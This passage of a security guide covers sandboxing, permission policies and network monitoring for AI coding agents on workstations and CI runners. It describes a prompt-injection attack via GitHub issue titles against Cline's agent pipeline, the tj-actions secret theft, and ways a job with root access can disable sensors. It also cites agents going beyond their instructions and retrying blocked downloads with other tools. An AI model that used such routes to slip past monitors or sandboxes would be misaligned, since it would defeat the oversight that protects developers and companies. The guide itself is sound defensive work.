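| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts, if possible under its own user | Recommended | Covers hooks, skills and MCP startup scripts |
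| Give the sandbox its own kernel, for example in a virtual machine | Recommended | Limits the damage from a flaw in the kernel |
| Require approval every time an action would break the isolation | Recommended | One approval shouldn't cover later actions |
| Supply secrets only where a task needs them | Recommended | Keeps them out of the agent's environment |
| Clear out or replace the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Stops code and secrets from accumulating |

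For the third control, NVIDIA wants developers to make any changes to an agent's settings by editing the file by hand, with no approval button. Claude Code's sandbox partly implements this by blocking commands from changing Claude Code's settings, hooks and MCP configuration. Anthropic's list of protected paths doesn't include project instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `.cursorrules`, which NVIDIA also wants to protect, so an administrator has to add them.

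Whether a company should use a separate kernel depends on how much it trusts ordinary containers. A Docker container shares the host's kernel. Lu and colleagues count 37 published vulnerabilities in Docker over ten years, five of them rated above 9 out of 10 for severity, but only one in gVisor, which puts a second kernel between the program and the host. Far more people use and examine Docker, so the counts exaggerate the difference, but a shared kernel gives an attacker more to attack.

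NVIDIA arranges the permissions in four tiers:

1. The company forbids access to critical files outside the workspace, and no developer can override this.
2. The agent can read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files.
3. The company allows particular operations that a task needs, such as reading one SSH key for GitLab.
4. Everything else is off, but the developer can approve individual cases.

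Blocking reads outside the workspace is only recommended, which seems too weak for many developers' machines. An agent that can read a cloud key and use GitHub could still leak the key despite the two mandatory limits, on network access and writes. Where long-lived keys remain in the home folder, a company should also make the read limit mandatory, at least for the folders that hold them.

NVIDIA says operating-system limits should make lists of forbidden commands redundant, although such lists can help if someone has misconfigured the sandbox. This is right for a machine with a working sandbox. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, so defenders there have to rely more on command rules and EDR.

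### Which programs to block, ask about or log

A list of names can still remove old tools that nobody needs and make the agent ask before actions with lasting effects. The table below is a starting point and assumes the sandbox is on wherever the agent has one.

| Program | Treatment | Enforced by | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mshta`, which runs scripts from web-style files on Windows | Block for everyone | Application control | Few developers need it, and attackers use it to run code |
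| `bitsadmin` | Block for everyone | Application control | PowerShell has newer commands for the same transfers |
| `certutil` | Block under an agent only | Agent rules and EDR | Administrators use it for certificates, but an agent rarely needs it |
| `ngrok` and other tunnel programs | Block under an agent only | Agent rules, EDR and the domain list | A developer may have approval to share a page, but an agent shouldn't publish one unasked |
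| `docker` | Ask | Agent rules | It runs outside Claude Code's sandbox and can reach much of the machine |
| `git push` | Ask | Agent rules | It sends code to other people |
| `curl` | Log | EDR, with the sandbox limiting its destinations | Agents use it constantly, and Python can do the same job |
| Bash and Python | Log | EDR, with the sandbox limiting files and network | Almost every task needs them |

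The "ask" rows work even when Claude Code approves other sandboxed commands automatically, because a rule for a particular command still prompts the user. Companies will sort some programs differently depending on their work. For example, a team that manages certificates all day may want its agents to use `certutil`, and could log it instead.

### From inventory to enforcement

Suppose a company with 1,100 developer machines wants to turn off `mshta` and `bitsadmin`, forbid permission bypass, and limit agents' commands to the project folder and approved domains. If it applies all these restrictions at once, it will break work that the security team didn't know about.

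The team starts with an inventory drawn from a month of existing records. It lists the agents and operating systems in use, the domains that the agents' descendant processes contacted, the folders those processes wrote to, and the machines that ran either of the two old programs. Counting machines is more useful than counting events, because one scheduled job can produce thousands of events.

The team then runs the application control rules in audit mode, which doesn't block anything. Suppose the `bitsadmin` rule would have blocked something on 14 machines, 12 of them because of one old update script. Rewriting that script removes most of the problem without adding an exception to the rule. But a 30-day trial can miss rare work. If every machine runs a job on the same day once a quarter, the trial has about a one-in-three chance of including it, no matter how many machines take part.

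The team can start by leaving the sandbox's network permission prompts on, so that developers approve or deny each new domain Claude Code tries to reach. Domains that many developers approve become candidates for the shared allowlist.

Each exception to the sandbox should grant as little access as possible. If `terraform` needs to write to one more folder, the team can permit that folder and keep the command in the sandbox. Excluding `terraform` from the sandbox would give it the developer's full access. Excluding a command that takes its instructions from a project file is especially risky, because the agent can edit the file before running the command.

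Anthropic advises checking that a policy has arrived on one machine before sending it to the rest. The company could then pilot the policy with 30 developers who cover every operating system and the main kinds of work. If none of the 30 has a serious problem, up to about 10% of all developers, or 110 people, could still have one. A second stage with 300 developers and no serious problems would lower that limit to about 1%, or 11 people.

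The pilot should also test whether the controls work. A developer can ask the agent to create a harmless file in the home folder and confirm that the command fails. Typing the command at Claude Code's own shell prompt is not a valid test, because commands typed there usually run outside the sandbox.

**Enforcement.** For Claude Code on macOS and Linux, the final policy could look like this. It extends the example in Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*:

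```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable",
    "deny": [
      "Read(~/.aws/**)",
      "Read(~/.ssh/**)",
      "Edit(CLAUDE.md)"
    ],
    "ask": [
      "Bash(git push *)",
      "Bash(docker *)"
    ]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "excludedCommands": ["docker compose *"],
    "network": {
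      "allowManagedDomainsOnly": true,
      "allowedDomains": [
        "registry.npmjs.org",
        "git.example.com"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The rule for `~/.ssh` stops git from using the SSH keys there, so this company's developers would connect to its git server over HTTPS. The domain list limits shell commands but not Claude's own web tool, which needs separate rules. Developers can still exclude commands from the sandbox in their personal settings, so the team should keep checking the process records for agents' commands that run outside it.

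This file must not go to native Windows machines. Claude Code has no sandbox there, so `failIfUnavailable` would make it exit at startup. The company can send Windows machines a separate policy without the sandbox settings, or have Windows developers run Claude Code in WSL2.

**Requesting access.** When an action is blocked, the developer needs to know which rule blocked it and how to request a change. Palo Alto Networks' product shows the company's own message in the agent's chat and lets the developer request an exclusion there. Codex lets an administrator attach an explanation to a rule, and OpenAI recommends that the explanation name an alternative. OpenAI's example forbids `rm` and suggests `git clean -fd`, which also deletes files, so administrators should choose alternatives carefully.

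A good explanation may help the agent too. An agent told only that a download failed will probably try another tool, as Codex did. If the message includes the company's approved way to install Python, the agent has a reason to use that instead. When a person has to decide on a request, the team can grant access for one project and a limited time.

Before the rollout, Elastic told its staff what its hooks would record, who could see the records and why, and it reports no objections to the basic idea. Elastic was only recording, and a company that plans to block programs has more to explain. Its announcement should include the request process, so that developers know about it before their first block.

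The test with the harmless file is worth repeating after every agent update. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, for example, a project's settings could re-enable unsandboxed retries that the developer's own settings forbade. Managed settings can specify a minimum version, which stops older copies from starting but doesn't end sessions that are already open.

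## Monitoring and restricting agents on CI runners

Many of the restrictions in the previous section rely on a developer to approve an action or request an exception. On a CI runner nobody is there to do either, so the team has to decide before the job starts which actions and exceptions to allow.

Most of the evidence below comes from GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists jobs, and each job is a series of steps that run on one runner. A step runs either a command or an action, which is a reusable component, often from someone else's repository. GitHub supplies runners as fresh virtual machines, but companies can also supply their own, which GitHub calls self-hosted runners.

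Coding agents now run on CI runners too. GitHub's Copilot coding agent works on a task in an environment powered by GitHub Actions, then opens a pull request, as GitHub's *Network configuration changes for Copilot coding agent* (2026) explains. GitHub Agentic Workflows turns a maintainer's plain-English description of a chore, such as sorting new issues, into a workflow that runs a coding agent. It became generally available on October 28, 2026, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*.

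### How a runner differs from a workstation

| | Workstation | Runner | Effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Years | Often a single job | The sensor must send its events before the machine disappears |
| Work | Changes daily | Mostly the same steps each time | Past runs are a good guide to the next one |
| People | A developer can explain an action | Nobody is present | Analysts depend on the records |
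| Credentials | The developer's own | Often tokens that publish packages or deploy software | One theft can reach every user of the software |
| Input | Mostly from colleagues | Issues and pull requests from anyone, if the repository is public | Strangers can influence what runs |

Some of the earlier signals need to be interpreted differently on CI runners. A startup entry on a temporary runner disappears with the machine, but one on a reused self-hosted runner could affect the next job. Self-hosted runners also often have access to private systems so they can deploy software there. Microsoft's *Designing GitHub Actions Runners on Private AKS* points out that this access makes the runner part of the security boundary.

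The German article *GitHub Actions Retention* reports that GitHub used to keep the history of workflow runs for more than 400 days. Since October 1, 2026, the history expires with the logs, after at most 90 days for public repositories. A team that may need to investigate an older attack has to keep its own copy of these records.

### Baselines with and without an agent

Suppose a test job has run 200 times and always contacted the same five addresses. If the runs are independent, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a harmless new address in any one run is below about 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%. At 20 runs a day, an alert on every new address would average at most about one false alarm every three days. In practice, harmless new addresses appear in batches, for example when someone updates the packages, but a team can usually match them to a change in the repository.

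An agent makes the job much less predictable. For *Securing GitHub Copilot in GitHub Actions with Harden-Runner*, Kurmi (2025) recorded Copilot writing a small Python program that puts text into an image and reads it back. The run contacted at least seven hosts, including npm's registry, two hosts for Python packages and two for system packages. All were legitimate, but a task in another language would need different hosts. If one agent run in ten contacted a harmless new address, 20 runs a day would cause two false alarms daily.

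A team can restore some predictability by doing the routine work before the agent starts. If fixed steps check out the code and install the packages, the agent may need network access to little more than its model's API, so the list of expected destinations for its step can be short.

### Runtime monitoring with Harden-Runner

Harden-Runner, from the security company StepSecurity, is a sensor designed for runners. On a standard GitHub-hosted runner, the team adds it as the first step of the job. On a self-hosted virtual machine, the team builds it into the machine's image. StepSecurity's *Harden-Runner* lists what it records:

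- the domains and addresses that each process contacts
- each process, with its arguments and its parent's process number
- the names of files written to the working folder, and the process that wrote them

Process and file events require the paid Enterprise tier.

Harden-Runner also links every event to a workflow step. A connection from `node` means little on its own, but is odd in a step that only checks code formatting. The link is less useful for agents because most of what an agent does for a task would probably appear under the same step. In Kurmi's recording, git traffic from the agent's session appeared under a step called "Processing Request". Kurmi also claims that the product can show which prompt led to which operation, but StepSecurity's list of collected data doesn't include prompts. To match prompts to operations, a team still has to join the events with the agent's own log,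 as on a workstation.

The usual rollout has four stages:

1. The team starts in audit mode.
2. Harden-Runner compiles a list of destinations from the current and earlier runs of the job.
3. The team reviews the list and removes anything it can't explain, because the list would also include an attacker's address if the attack began during the audit.
4. The team switches to block mode, and Harden-Runner refuses every destination that isn't on the list.

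In audit mode, the product can still alert the team when a job contacts an unusual address. According to StepSecurity's *Detections*, it sends these alerts only once the job's baseline is stable, so a new workflow gets none at first. StepSecurity also keeps a central list of addresses from known attacks and blocks them even in audit mode. A customer's allowlist can't override this list, so a compromised workflow can't approve the attacker's server.

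Other detections don't need a baseline. Harden-Runner raises an alert when a job starts a container with broad powers over its host, when a shell appears to be under remote control, or when a process reads the memory of `Runner.Worker`, the program that runs the job and holds its decrypted secrets. GitHub masks secrets in the logs, but that doesn't protect them in memory. StepSecurity says legitimate workflows have no reason to read this memory, so false alarms should be rare. That should remain true when the job runs an agent, which may inspect the memory of a program it is debugging but doesn't need to read the runner's. A team can set Harden-Runner to end the job automatically when one of these alerts fires.

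### The tj-actions attack, March 2025

`tj-actions/changed-files` is an action that lists the files a pull request changes. More than 20,000 repositories used it when an attacker compromised it in March 2025. The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker moved the action's version tags to a malicious commit. Workflows that referred to the action by tag ran the new code the next time they started, although nothing in their own repositories had changed.
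2. The new code downloaded a script from a page hosted by GitHub.
3. The script read the memory of `Runner.Worker` and extracted secrets.
4. The code printed the secrets in the build log in encoded form. In a public repository, anyone could read them there.

The first signal was the download, which came from an address that the jobs had not contacted before. StepSecurity says its baseline alert uncovered the attack for this reason. This is a vendor's account of its own success, but it fits what the attack did. The job's history was better evidence than the address itself, because the address belonged to GitHub and a reputation check would probably have approved it.

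The secrets leaked through the log, so blocking uploads to unknown servers would not have protected them. An allowlist could have stopped the attack earlier by blocking the script's download, as long as it didn't include every GitHub address.

GitHub has since added two relevant features. *GitHub Actions workflow lockfiles in public preview* (2026) introduces a file that ties each action to an exact commit, so a moved tag no longer changes what runs. Someone still has to review the locked commit to check that it's safe. *Secret scanning detects secrets in GitHub Actions workflow logs* (2026) announces a scan that starts after a run completes. The scan looks for the known formats of providers' keys, so it might have missed the encoded secrets in this attack.

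Harden-Runner is itself a third-party action. Kurmi's sample workflow refers to it by the tag `v2`, which leaves the workflow open to the same kind of attack. A team should pin it to a reviewed commit, like any other action.

### The network defaults of two agents

Copilot's agent comes with a firewall that limits its connections. According to Kurmi (2025), the firewall is on by default, and teams can allow access to other resources.

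Anthropic's Claude Code action runs Claude Code in a workflow that the team writes. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and GitHub-hosted runners have allowed all outbound traffic, so the agent's commands can presumably connect to any address unless the team adds a filter.

These defaults can change. For example, GitHub changed the network configuration of Copilot's agent on self-hosted runners and on larger runners in private Azure networks on February 27, 2026. A team can check the current behaviour by having the agent request a harmless page that it shouldn't be able to reach. The team should also test requests from setup steps and MCP servers, because a firewall around the agent's shell commands may not cover them.

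### An agent in Cline's pipeline, February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its developers set up a workflow in which Claude Code sorted new issues in their GitHub repository. Anyone could open an issue, and its title became part of Claude Code's prompt.

In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed how this could give an attacker control of Cline's releases. A prompt injection in a title could make the agent install a package that ran the attacker's code on the runner. The sorting job didn't have the tokens for publishing Cline, but it shared a build cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse, with the release workflow, which did. An attacker who altered the cached files could run code in the release job.

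Khan says another person found his tests and used the method against Cline. On February 17, someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool with an added script that installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant. The package was available for about eight hours.

A baseline of network destinations could easily have missed the first stage, because GitHub and the npm registry are on most allowlists. The process record would have been more useful, since a job that sorts issues doesn't need to install packages.

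Separating the jobs would have been a stronger defence. An agent that reads text from strangers should not be able to write to a cache that a release job uses. By September 2026, GitHub had added a `cache-mode` setting that limits a workflow's or job's access to the cache.

### Filtering inside and outside the runner

Harden-Runner enforces its list from inside the runner, where it can record the process and step behind each connection. But the code it is supposed to restrict runs on the same machine. On GitHub's standard Linux runners, a job can use the administrator account, root, without a password, which lets it stop a sensor or change the machine's network rules. On Linux, Harden-Runner can detect tampering with its own agent, but the secrets may already have been stolen by the time anyone reads the alert.

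A filter outside the runner avoids this problem. Two companies that rent out runners for GitHub Actions offer one:

- Depot filters connections at the network level by address or host name. Depot's *Use egress filters for GitHub Actions runners* notes that its runners allow every connection until an administrator changes the rules.
- Namespace limits runners to a list of domains that already includes the minimum for communicating with GitHub, according to Namespace's *Changelog #16*. Chase, in *Changelog #21*, adds a dashboard of allowed and denied connections, grouped by domain.

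A process with root on the runner can't change rules that the network enforces. But a network filter can't identify which process opened a connection, so its records are less useful in an investigation.

Where to block connections should depend largely on whether the job can get root access. If it can, a job that runs strangers' code, or an agent that reads their text, needs a filter outside the runner. If the team can remove administrator rights from the job, a filter inside the runner is harder to switch off and may be enough. A company that can afford both an outside filter and a sensor inside the runner can use the filter to block connections and the sensor to explain them.

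Neither filter stops theft through a permitted host such as `github.com`. More detailed rules can help, but only if they include the request path. In Copilot's run, Kurmi took a POST request to `git-upload-pack` as a sign that the agent was preparing code changes. Despite the path's name, git uses it to download code and uses `git-receive-pack` to upload. A rule that blocked all POST requests to GitHub would therefore break ordinary checkouts.

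### What GitHub planned and what it shipped

In *What's coming to our GitHub Actions 2026 security roadmap* (March 2026), GitHub promised monitoring and an outer filter for its own runners.

The Actions Data Stream would send records of workflow runs, jobs and the actions they use to a company's storage in Amazon S3 or Azure in near real time. GitHub guarantees to deliver each event at least once, so a team may receive duplicates and should remove them before counting events. The stream would include network activity later, and GitHub described process and file monitoring only as a future goal. A team would still need a sensor such as Harden-Runner to detect a process that reads the runner's memory.

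The egress firewall would run outside the virtual machine, and GitHub says even an attacker with root access couldn't bypass it. It could filter by domain, address range and HTTP method, and a monitoring mode would come before enforcement. GitHub also promises to link each request to the command that made it. A firewall outside the machine can't see commands, so this link presumably depends on a component inside the runner, which an attacker with root access could tamper with.

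The target dates below count from March 2026:

| Planned feature | Target for public preview | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfiles for workflows | June to September | Public preview on October 14 |
| Rules on who and what can start a workflow | June to September | Public preview by September |
| Secrets limited to particular workflows or branches | June to September | No launch in GitHub's list of Actions posts as of September |
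| Actions Data Stream | June to September | The same |
| Egress firewall | September to December | The same, with time left before the deadline |

GitHub's annual conference at the end of October came after that list, so a team should check the changelog before buying or building a substitute.

With the new rules on starting workflows, an administrator can decide whether Copilot may trigger a workflow and can forbid `pull_request_target`, an event that can give a workflow access to secrets even when an outsider's pull request triggered it. The roadmap describes an evaluation mode that shows which runs a rule would have blocked.

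GitHub also released a package firewall for Enterprise Cloud customers. *GitHub package firewall in public preview* (2026) describes a service between runners and package registries that checks packages for signs of malware. Administrators can also set a cooldown period for new packages. Cursor installed the malicious LiteLLM version six minutes after its release, which a one-day cooldown would have prevented. But each runner has to be configured to use the service, so it doesn't replace a filter on all outbound traffic.

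Some changes require no work from the team. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that many of the changes between March and July altered defaults instead of adding options. ilsoftware.it's *GitHub blocca Actions sospette con nuovo sistema di approvazione manuale* reports that GitHub now holds suspicious workflows in public repositories until someone with write access approves them. GitHub hasn't disclosed its criteria or how often it stops harmless workflows, so a team can't count on this check to catch a particular attack.

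Companies on GitHub's Enterprise plan can also send the Copilot agent's session activity to the same place as their audit log, according to GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise*. This feature is still in public preview.

### A sixth destination

Suppose a company tests its web shop on every code change. After 200 runs in audit mode, the job has five expected destinations:

| Destination | Step | Purpose |
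|---|---|---|
| `github.com` | Check out the code | Download the source |
| `nodejs.org` | Set up Node.js | Download the interpreter |
| `registry.npmjs.org` | Install packages | Download dependencies |
| `api.github.com` | Report the result | Mark the change as passed or failed |
| `reports.example.com` | Upload the report | Send results to the company's dashboard |

The team puts these in block mode:

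```yaml
- uses: step-security/harden-runner@REVIEWED_COMMIT
  with:
    egress-policy: block
    allowed-endpoints: >
      github.com:443
      nodejs.org:443
      registry.npmjs.org:443
      api.github.com:443
      reports.example.com:443
```

In run 201, a `node` process tries to contact `cdn.example.net` during the step that installs packages. Harden-Runner blocks the connection and the build fails. The job holds a GitHub token and a token for the dashboard.

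The analyst first compares this run with the last successful one:

| What the records show | Decision |
|---|---|
| The change under test adds a browser-testing package, and the package's documentation names this address for its downloads | Add the address for this job only, and have someone review it together with the new package |
| Nothing in the repository has changed, but an action's tag now points to a different commit | Treat it as an attack: stop the workflow, save the records and replace both tokens |
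| Nothing has changed, and the cause is unclear | Keep the block, pause the workflow and check whether other jobs contacted the same address |
| An agent ran in this step and chose the download itself | Keep the block, read the agent's log and install the tool in a fixed step if the task needs it |

The second row describes the pattern of the tj-actions attack. Replacing the tokens makes sense even though the connection failed, because the code that attempted it may have leaked them another way, such as through the log. In audit mode, the connection would have succeeded, so the team should also replace the tokens in the third case unless it quickly finds a harmless cause.

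### Costs particular to runners

Someone has to maintain the allowlists. Suppose a company has 400 jobs, each of which needs a new address once a quarter, or about 65 working days:

400 ÷ 65 ≈ 6 changes per day

At ten minutes each, these changes take about an hour a day. Shared allowlists reduce the work but give every job access to addresses that only some jobs need. StepSecurity lets a team store policies centrally, so the team at least doesn't have to edit each workflow file. Jobs with an agent will need more changes than other jobs, unless the team moves most of their downloads into fixed steps.

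A list that omits a needed address also breaks builds. The audit can miss addresses that only rarely used jobs need, so a job that publishes an urgent fix may fail. The team should run such jobs once in audit mode and decide in advance who may approve a new address when a release is waiting. Otherwise, someone under pressure is likely to switch off the filter for the whole job.

Protection also varies by operating system. Block mode reached GitHub-hosted macOS and Windows runners only with Harden-Runner 2.20.0, which Kurmi announced in July 2026. StepSecurity's current list still has large gaps:

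| Capability | Linux | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block addresses that aren't on the allowlist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Record processes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detect changes to source files during the build | Yes | Yes | No |
| Record the method and path of HTTPS requests | Yes | No | No |
| Detect suspicious processes and reads of the runner's memory | Yes | No | No |
| Detect tampering with the sensor | Yes | No | No |

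StepSecurity's documentation is inconsistent about Windows. It mentions a Windows method for the memory alert, although the list above limits the alert to Linux. StepSecurity also says its central blocklist applies to every protected workflow, but the same list excludes Windows. A company with Windows runners should test both features before relying on them.

Harden-Runner doesn't record file writes on Linux runners that the company reuses between jobs, even though those are the runners where a planted file could affect the next job. The free tier covers only public repositories, and the detections described above require the Enterprise tier.

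The sensor sends its records to StepSecurity's servers in the United States. The company says it doesn't collect file contents, secret values or environment variables. But it does collect process arguments, so a team should first remove any passwords from the commands in its build scripts.

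## What stronger controls cost developers, and how to choose a level

When a control on a runner blocks a harmless action, a build fails and someone corrects the control's list. On a workstation, the same mistake interrupts a developer, who may click past the control, switch it off or move to a tool the company doesn't manage. A control that takes up too much of developers' time can therefore leave the machine less secure than a looser one.

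### Approval prompts and habituation

The simplest control in a coding agent is to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates prove little on their own, because most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval.

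A better test is whether people notice a dangerous command. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline would be expected from habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it without consequences.

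The testers weren't risking their own files, so developers on their own laptops may be more careful. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start, which would explain part of the decline. Anthropic published the experiment to argue for its own alternative to prompts.

Independent studies also suggest that many users pay little attention to permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (respondents could give more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts.

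Habituation also seems to affect code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer inline comments. Approval of pull requests written by people fell in the same repositories, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient overall. But some may have learned, correctly, that the agents' work was usually sound.

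Users who read approval prompts carefully can still lack the information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information about what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

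Some of the attention that users stop giving to approval prompts goes to watching the agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Watching can work when one agent runs at a readable pace, but it works less well with several agents or with one that runs a command every two seconds.

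### Two ways to reduce the prompts

A sandbox lets the agent work without asking as long as it stays within set limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, which would reduce 50 prompts in a session to eight. Even a developer who stayed as alert as the testers were early in their sessions would still approve about five in six dangerous commands. Most of the sandbox's security benefit must therefore come from its limits, not from better attention to the remaining prompts.

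NVIDIA warns about habituation but also wants a fresh approval every time an action would break the isolation. The two positions are compatible only if such requests are rare. A company can make them rare by allowlisting the domains and folders that developers routinely need.

The other way is to have a second model review the actions, as Claude Code's auto mode does. In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It did slightly worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, missing 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

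Auto mode also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. At the 65 to 100 actions a day estimated for Elastic's machines, a developer would see one wrong block every three or four days. The agent can usually find another way to proceed. Anthropic still says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users of the two modes may have given their agents different work, so auto mode may not account for the whole difference.

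### Slower builds

Security software can slow a build by scanning the files the build opens and checking each new program before it runs. Agents cause both delays more often because they rebuild and retest after many of their edits.

The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2025) timed the checks on a small command-line tool that a Mac mini had run before, but not for some weeks. The malware scan took 0.126 seconds, compared with 0.030 seconds on an older version of macOS. A freshly compiled test program is new to the system, so it probably gets a similar scan. If an agent rebuilds 50 test programs 20 times a day, and the Mac scans them one after another, the delay is:

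50 × 20 × 0.126 s ≈ 2 minutes per day

Developers can avoid some of these checks by adding their terminal to the Developer Tools list in the Mac's privacy settings. According to the documentation for nextest, a test runner for Rust programs, the exemption also applies to the terminal's child processes. It should therefore cover an agent started from that terminal and any program the agent downloads and runs, and saving two minutes a day doesn't justify exempting them.

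File operations can be a bigger problem. Broadcom's *Carbon Black Cloud* support page describes a fault in older Mac versions of its EDR sensor that made `git status` take four to five seconds, compared with less than one second without the sensor. Bypassing the sensor didn't help, though Broadcom has since fixed the fault. A team investigating a slow machine should therefore compare it with one that has no sensor, not just one with the sensor in bypass mode.

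Many companies exclude the source code folder from antivirus scanning on Windows, which Microsoft (2023) calls "a commonly deployed configuration". The agent also writes most of its files in that folder, so the scan would miss a malicious program that it downloads there. An EDR product may still record process starts despite the antivirus exclusion, but a team should test this.

Microsoft's *Protect Dev Drive using performance mode* explains that on Dev Drive, a type of storage volume meant for code, Defender lets a file open and scans it afterwards. This protects less than an immediate scan, since a program may start before the scan finishes, but more than an exclusion, which prevents the scan.

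The published speed gains don't measure how much time scanning adds. TechRadar's *Microsoft Defender Antivirus is getting a new performance mode* quotes a Microsoft executive's claim of a speed gain of up to 30% from Dev Drive and performance mode together. In Microsoft's test, a codebase of more than 500 C# projects built 14% faster on Dev Drive, but the whole gain came from the file system because Microsoft had excluded the code from scanning both before and after the move.

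A team can measure the slowdown by running the same build ten times each with scanning on, with the folder excluded, and on a test machine without the sensor. Recording events is less of a concern because the research monitors described earlier added only a few percent overhead.

### Blocked work and workarounds

Turning existing alerts into automatic blocks would stop a lot of legitimate work. Fishbein reports that Anthropic's genuine Claude Desktop installer set off a rule called "Ransomware Operations detected" at several customers. If the rule had blocked the installer, nobody at those companies could have installed Claude Desktop, even if the company had approved it.

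| Blocked work | Why a control might stop it | A narrower control |
|---|---|---|
| Attaching a debugger to a running program | The debugger reads another process's memory, as password-stealing software does | Protect browsers and the system's login processes, and permit debugging of the project's own programs |
| Installing a package | Its install script downloads a file from an unapproved address | Approve the address for that project, or keep a checked copy of the file on a company server |
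| Starting a local web server | A program that opens a port can resemble a remote shell | Permit ports that only the same machine can reach |
| Installing an approved agent | The installer unpacks and starts programs, as malware does | Exempt the installer by signature and path |

A company can learn how much work its controls stop by recording each access request and how long the developer waited for an answer. That record also shows which rule to fix first.

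Developers who wait too long find ways around the controls. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules that permit nearly as much, such as one allowing all Python code. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these two figures are shares of all users or of those who wrote rules. In addition, 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

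*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" silently extends what the agent may do. The developer makes the choice once, and nothing reminds them of it later.

Some developers build a replacement approval tool. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who wrote one that sent sensitive actions to a person over Slack for approval. His colleagues hated the prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous. He dropped the project when auto mode became available.

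Others may switch to a personal account or another agent, which can remove both the company's limits and its hook records. Suppose strict limits stop 90% of attacks in the sessions they cover but push 20% of sessions to unmanaged tools. If attacks are spread evenly across sessions, the strict limits stop 72% of all attacks (0.9 × 0.8). Looser limits that stop 80% of attacks in the sessions they cover and push away only 5% of sessions would stop 76% (0.8 × 0.95), and the security team would keep its records of 95% of sessions instead of 80%.

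### Privacy and employment rules

Monitoring an agent also records how its user works. Elastic treats its hook logs as useful in aggregate but sensitive when tied to one person. It removed access to the logs' fields from general security roles, so only the small team that runs the system can read them. The logging script collects commands, file paths and tool names, but no prompts, model replies or file contents. It deletes local copies after 30 days.

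If another company copies Elastic's design, its logs may capture private text. Commands can contain passwords or commit messages, and the log also keeps the agent's original event, which might include file contents if the agent supplies them with a read or an edit. The team should inspect those events and remove any private fields before storing them. One of Elastic's dashboards also shows activity per user, which a manager could misuse to compare developers' output.

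Leaving out prompts protects developers but removes the analyst's best evidence of what the agent was supposed to do. A company could keep the conversations on the model provider's systems and retrieve one only during an investigation, with approval from someone outside the security team.

In the European Union, a log of commands tied to a named developer is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation. The employer needs a legal basis for collecting it under Article 6, such as a legitimate interest in security. Consent is usually a poor basis because employees can't easily refuse their employer. The regulation also sets these duties:

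- **Purpose, amount and storage (Article 5):** the employer may collect only what a stated purpose requires and keep it only as long as necessary. It generally can't reuse security logs to rate developers' performance.
- **Notice (Article 13):** the employer must tell staff what it collects, why, and who receives it.
- **Impact assessment (Article 35):** the employer must assess the risks in advance if the monitoring is likely to create a high risk for the people it covers.

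Elastic's notice before its rollout is the kind of step Article 13 requires. A company that keeps transcripts for six years, the provider's default, would need a reason to keep them that long.

Notice alone may not be enough in Germany. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives works councils, which employees elect, a say in technical systems that monitor behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to systems capable of such monitoring, even if the employer has another purpose. Where a council exists, the company should reach an agreement with it before switching on the hooks.

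### The case for recording without blocking

Elastic records agent activity without blocking it because, it says, "An agent rollout that slows developers down gets uninstalled." Elastic collected nearly a million events within a week of the company-wide rollout. A company that blocks broadly will mostly block legitimate work, going by Intezer's alert data.

Some models have also become good at resisting prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each for Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and an average of 0.09% succeeded with permission prompts bypassed. But 19% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex with full access, so a company that allows several agents can't base its controls on the most resistant one.

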